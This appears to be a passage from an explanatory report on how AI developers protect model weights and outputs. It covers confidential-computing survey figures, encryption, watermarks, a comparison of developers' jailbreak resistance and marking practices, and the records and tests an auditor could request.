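Bues adds the first two rows together and says 75% of organisations already use confidential computing. But a pilot may be one engineer trying a virtual machine for a week, so the 18.3% is a better guide to how many organisations depend on a TEE for real work. Even that figure is probably too high for companies in general, because everyone in the survey helped to specify or develop systems that handle confidential or regulated data. The survey also covers all kinds of computing, so a bank that processes payments in a TEE counts as a user even if it has never run an AI model in one.

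Only 73% of respondents were familiar or very familiar with confidential computing, but nearly 94% said their organisation was using, testing or planning to use it. So at least one in five reported current or planned use of a technology they didn't claim to know well. They may have been modest about their knowledge, or may have confused confidential computing with ordinary encryption.

### Protections that are harder to count

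Large cloud companies generally encrypt stored files by default with keys they manage themselves, so almost any firm that rents storage could truthfully say that its weights are encrypted. This would make a survey about encryption at rest hard to interpret. It would be more useful to ask firms who can use the key and who can edit its policy.

A count of weight watermarks based on public statements, by contrast, would probably be too low. A thief who knows about a mark can try to remove it, so a company that marks its weights has a reason not to disclose it.

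A manager might answer yes to a survey question about adversarial testing because a contractor spent a week trying to get harmful answers from the chatbot, even though nobody has tested whether the weights can be stolen. The answer also wouldn't show whether the company fixed anything afterwards.

### Comparing the large developers

Outsiders can try to jailbreak any model they can access, so models' resistance to attack is easier to compare than their developers' private testing. The table shows FAR.AI's results alongside the evidence on marking.

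| Developer | On the marking code's list for providers, November 2026 | Marks on pictures in the 2025 study | Universal jailbreaks found by FAR.AI, random and expert-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Not in the study | 0 and 0 (Claude Fable 5) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Signed metadata | 0 and 0 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Google | Yes | Invisible watermark and metadata | 18 and 231 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
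| xAI | No | Metadata | 63 and 385 (Grok 4.5) |

A company can be strong on one protection and weak on another. Google was the only one of the three image providers compared here with an invisible watermark, and it has marked Gemini's text since 2024. But its model was far easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but didn't release it then, and explained why at the time. Anthropic began marking Claude's text only in August 2026, when the law took effect.

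The companies also responded differently to the two EU codes. In the summer of 2025, Meta refused to sign the code for general-purpose models, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. A year later, Meta signed the providers' section of the marking code, but xAI didn't. Judging both companies by only one of the codes would therefore be misleading.

Weight security is much harder to compare. Anthropic's design for running Claude in TEEs was still early research when the company described it in 2025. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for contributing to the SL5 draft. They add that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in the document, and helping to write a standard doesn't mean a company meets it.

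The EU's code for general-purpose models won't make this comparison much easier for the public. Signatories report their security measures to the AI Office and publish only summaries, "as necessary". The AI Office may soon know which developer protects its weights best, but customers will probably still have to rely on what each company discloses.

### Why practice is so uneven

Commercial interests explain much of the difference in image marks. Adding metadata to a picture costs almost nothing, but a visible mark spoils the product for the many customers who want pictures that don't look artificial. Some smaller companies therefore put a visible mark on free pictures and charge for removing it. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies use invisible marks partly for their own benefit. Many of these companies run social networks or search engines and don't want them to fill up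 with unidentified AI pictures. They also train new models on data from the internet, and training on AI output can make a model worse.

The main difficulty with TEEs seems to be expertise. In IDC's survey, 84.5% of respondents named checking attestation as a challenge and 74.7% named a lack of skilled staff, while only 21.3% named slower performance. Respondents may have underestimated the importance of managing keys over their lifetime. Just 16.3% mentioned it, even though a loose key policy can make a TEE useless.

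In the same survey, 68.2% of respondents also complained that cloud providers' approaches were inconsistent and could lock them in, and 62.2% mentioned a lack of standards. A firm that has built its key checks around one cloud's attestation format may have to rebuild them to move to another, which is a good reason to delay, especially if the firm has no security team.

Legal duties push companies towards protections that benefit other people. A watermark on a picture helps the public but brings little direct benefit to the company that adds it, so lawmakers have a reason to require it. Encrypting the weights mostly helps the company, so lawmakers can usually leave that decision to the company. A very dangerous model is an exception because a thief could use it to harm other people, which is why the systemic-risk rules cover security.

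Secrecy makes it hard to tell a careful company from a careless one. A developer has a good reason not to disclose where it keeps its weights, but Nemecek and colleagues argue that this reason doesn't apply to watermark settings. Attackers can remove a mark by paraphrasing without knowing how strong it is or which kinds of text it skips, so publishing those details wouldn't help them much. Companies could also produce matched texts with and without the mark quite cheaply, and Nemecek and colleagues conclude that the companies have chosen not to.

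### Models with public weights

A developer that publishes its weights has chosen not to keep them secret, so encrypting the public file or running it in a TEE to hide the weights would be pointless. The developer should still sign the file so that people can detect altered copies. A fair count of how many developers encrypt their weights would leave out those that publish them.

Output marks are harder to maintain on a public model because anyone can run it without the watermarking software. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest building marks into image models during training, so that it would take effort to remove the mark rather than to add it. They also suggest that Hugging Face could help enforce marking, because many developers distribute models through it. In 2025, only 2 of the 10 systems they tested there had a mark.

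Under the code for general-purpose models, the security commitment for a model ends when its developer publishes the weights. The commitment also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, so more private models will become exempt as public ones improve.

The exemption makes sense for public safety, since a criminal has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But it doesn't protect a company's investment. Even if the invented firm's model were large enough for the code to cover, a better public model could free the firm from the commitment. The firm would still lose business if a competitor got the weights, perhaps because the firm had trained the model for a speciality such as medical notes.

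### Evidence an auditor should request

A policy document shows what a company intends to do. An auditor also needs records of what happened and, for each protection, should run at least one test that would fail if the protection were missing.

| Protection | Records to request | Test to run |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Log of every attempt, exact version tested, budget, what testers weren't allowed to try, and repairs made | Repeat some of the successful attacks on the version now in use |
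| Encryption at rest | List of all copies of the weights, key policies, history of policy changes, and KMS logs | Try to load a stored copy with an account that shouldn't have access to the key |
| TEE | Share of servers and requests that use one, approved program versions, and recent attestation reports | Request new reports from randomly chosen servers and check them with independent software |
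| Weight watermark | Timestamped registration, list of which customer received which mark, and results on unrelated models | Ask the company to pick out its own models from a mixed set |
| Output watermark | Matched outputs with and without the mark, settings, detector error rates, and records of how keys are assigned | Generate text and pictures through an ordinary account and run them through the detector |

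The auditor should be suspicious of an adversarial testing report that lists no successful attacks. It's more likely that the testers had too little time or too narrow a task than that the model is excellent. The auditor should ask who chose the testers, who paid them and whether they were free to publish what they found. Interviewing one of the testers without the company present also helps.

The list of copies deserves particular attention because it includes only those that somebody remembered. The auditor can compare it with the firm's cloud bills and look for unexplained storage of about 140 GB, or about 35 GB for a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. Unlisted copies are likely to be in old backups and abandoned experiments. The firm should have few enough copies for the auditor to check them all, but at a larger company the auditor may have to take a sample. If 5% of the copies are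 unencrypted, a random sample of 20 has only a 64% chance of including at least one, and a 95% chance requires a sample of 59.

An auditor should test a TEE deployment at a busy hour, because a company may run its regular servers in TEEs but add ordinary ones when demand rises. If the company advertises "encryption in use", the auditor should also ask whether this means a TEE or cryptography alone. A large language model that answers within a few seconds is almost certainly not using homomorphic encryption.

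To test a weight watermark, the auditor can prepare four marked copies of the model, each fine-tuned or compressed, and mix them with four unrelated models. The company then has to identify its own four. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of getting all four right. The auditor should make the changes privately so that the company can't adjust its detector to suit them.

For an output watermark, the auditor's samples should include code, short answers and several languages, because the mark may be weak or absent in some of them. Some samples should come from a customer's app, where the mark may have been lost. The auditor should also run human texts through the detector. If it flags none of 300, the false-positive rate is probably below 1%, but checking a company's claim of a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 texts. These should include some texts by people writing in a second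 language and some human drafts that the model has lightly corrected, because a wrongly accused person is quite likely to have written one of these.
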